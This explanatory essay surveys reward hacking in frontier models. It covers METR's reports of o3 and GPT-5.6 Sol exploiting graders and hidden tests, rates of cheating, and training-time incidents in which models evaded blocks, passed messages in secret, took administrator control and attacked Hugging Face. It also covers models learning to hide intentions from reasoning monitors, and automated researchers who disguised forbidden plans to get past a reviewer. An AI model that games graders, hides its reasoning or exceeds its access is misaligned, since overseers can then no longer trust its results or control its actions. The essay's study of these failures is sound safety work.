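When language models write code or solve other checkable problems, a program called a grader can score the result. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 exploited graders. In one task, o3 had to write fast code for a graphics chip. It wrote code that searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, returned that answer, and disabled the step the grader needed to measure the true running time. When METR asked ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered no every time.

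Models receive no reward for their scores in METR's tests. METR treats o3's cheating in these tests as evidence that it learned to cheat during training, on tasks that were probably similar. The inference is reasonable, but the rate of cheating in an evaluation does not measure how often a model exploited its training reward.

Several other rates come from second-hand summaries. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) quotes one from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Others come from *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. All the rates in the table are from evaluations.

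| Model | Test | Share of runs with cheating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, early version | HCAST, mostly software tasks | 0.7% | METR |
| o3, early version | RE-Bench, AI research tasks | About 30% | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | MirrorCode, early version | About 80% | Rogero |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding problems | 45.0%, or 37.5% with an instruction not to cheat | *Reward Hacking* |
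| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | 37.5%, or 20.0% with the instruction | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible tasks in a graphical interface | 24.0%, or 31.6% with the instruction | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible tasks in a graphical interface | 13.3%, or 3.8% with the instruction | *Reward Hacking* |

The rates depend heavily on the test. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that models cheat more on RE-Bench because they can see the whole scoring function, though RE-Bench tasks may also be harder. Opus 4.6 cheated in 24% to 80% of runs, so cheating rates are useful for comparing models only within one test. Mythos Preview cheated less than Opus 4.6 on both kinds of impossible task. Rogero finds mixed results across other benchmarks on whether more capable models cheat more often.

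Telling a model not to cheat is an unreliable remedy. It helped with Mythos Preview, but there is no sign that such instructions helped much with o3. METR ran o3 20 times on one task with each of several instructions. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original instructions, in 80% when told not to cheat, and in 95% when told to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. The gap between 80% and 95% is three runs, which could easily be chance.

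These figures probably leave out some cheating. METR looked for cheating in runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both by inspecting unusually high scores and by having a second language model read the transcripts. Two cases were found by both methods, two more only by reading transcripts, and one more only by inspecting scores. If the two methods missed cases independently, about one further case would have escaped both. But subtle cheating is probably hard to find by either method, so the true number may be higher.

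### A time horizon between 11 and 270 hours

Cheating can also make a capability score almost meaningless. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software setup. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such runs:

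| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. Its standard method counts runs with cheating as failures, but the model might have succeeded in some of them without cheating. Discarding those runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

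This was an evaluation, so the scores were not used to train Sol. An outer loop that used the same tests as its objective would also need a rule for scoring cheating. If undetected cheating counted as success, the loop would select training methods that produced models better at cheating without being caught.

OpenAI gave METR access to the model and had the right to review and approve the post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

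### Exploits during training

There is less published evidence from training itself, and it rarely includes rates. Rogero's survey reports that Alibaba's Qwen Team blocked certain GitHub actions because agents could use them to cheat, and that the agents then tried other commands to get around the block. The survey also describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research tested what o3 does when human instructions conflict with what the grader rewards. The model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed.

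The most serious case Rogero describes comes from a talk by two OpenAI employees in August 2026. For more than two months, models in training exploited an internal software management system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed in early July. OpenAI then removed the models' access, patched the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon after they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks.

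In this case, people closed an exploit but kept training the model that had learned to use it. Rogero argues that training had reinforced the search for exploits in general. The sequence of events fits this explanation, but without a comparison model that never had access to the system, we can't tell how much of the later behaviour came from the earlier success.

People corrected the more visible faults faster. Flattery reached the public and lasted days, while the misuse of an internal system went unnoticed for months. Three incidents that a company chose to publish can't establish a general rule, and the record can't include exploits that nobody has noticed.

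When people find an exploit, they can penalize the model for using it or repair the grader so that the exploit no longer works. METR recommends repair. A penalty from an automatic monitor teaches the model to avoid cheating that the monitor can detect, but subtler cheating is still rewarded. In effect, the monitor becomes part of the learned reward and can also be overoptimized. Rogero cites an OpenAI study in which models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning learned to hide their intentions and continued to cheat.

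For this reason, a fall in observed cheating is ambiguous. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It said it could become more concerned if a future model showed much less visible misbehaviour. After its models caused security incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It found that biased reasoning had decreased in later models and hypothesizes that revised training environments are the reason.

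### What models generalize from learned exploits

A model that learns to exploit one grader may also learn other unintended behaviour. Anthropic studied this in *From Shortcuts to Sabotage* (November 2025). According to Rogero, learning to exploit rewards drastically increased such behaviour, including deception, disruption of monitors and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed it from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

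If this result holds widely, fixing a bad reward late does more than waste time, because the model may have acquired tendencies that no longer depend on the grader by the time people repair it. The feedback training also seems to have corrected the model only where people usually look, since a developer who tested it in ordinary conversation would have found nothing wrong.

Anthropic had more success with *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable. The method leaves the reward unchanged and is meant to limit what the model learns from exploiting it. The model may still exploit the grader, but it is then following its instructions, and the developers can see where the grader is weak. Rogero notes that nobody fully understands why this works and that later research found gaps. His summary gives no rates for any of these effects, so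 it is better evidence for their direction than for their size.

### Automated researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), which automated part of the human outer loop. The study used language models as researchers to find training methods that reduce ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. An earlier agent, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help.

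In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. Each copy read earlier results, proposed a method, wrote the code, trained a small open model and received a score from a separate evaluator. A smaller experiment used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training.

| | Small open models | Early Claude Opus 4.8 |
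|---|---|---|
| The researcher could change | Training method, including its loss, and training data; also the model's internal activations and how it generates text | Training data only |
| People had fixed | Target model, benchmarks, evaluator, and about 30 minutes of training on one processor | Target model, training method and the audit used for scoring |

In the main experiments, a monitor rejected the AI researchers' code if it used benchmark data, output from a larger model, or answers copied from the researchers themselves or any other leading model. So the researchers could change almost everything about training except the outer objective. Most of their methods did not learn a reward. On sycophancy, for example, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

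The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

The researchers maximized the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. Using the geometric mean makes it harder to succeed by exploiting a single benchmark. In a separate test, methods optimized on only one benchmark did not generalize.

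For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a benchmark that the researchers never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic's summary, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, against 20% for human researchers. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

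The methods made models worse at following precise instructions, which the safety scores did not measure. Scores for this skill fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A check was supposed to reject methods that damaged general ability, but it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. A search that rejects only large losses can be expected to find methods whose losses fall just below the limit, even if no researcher aims for this.

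In the experiment on an early Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 tested over 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one, with around 2,400 examples, raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same audit that produced this score, so the score is weaker evidence than results on the unseen benchmarks in the main experiments. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether any of the gains last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is where models learn many of their exploits.

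The automated researchers sometimes cheated too. A monitor, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, read their work afterwards and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, the researcher reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. Others copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that the automated researchers were not trying hard to evade the monitor.
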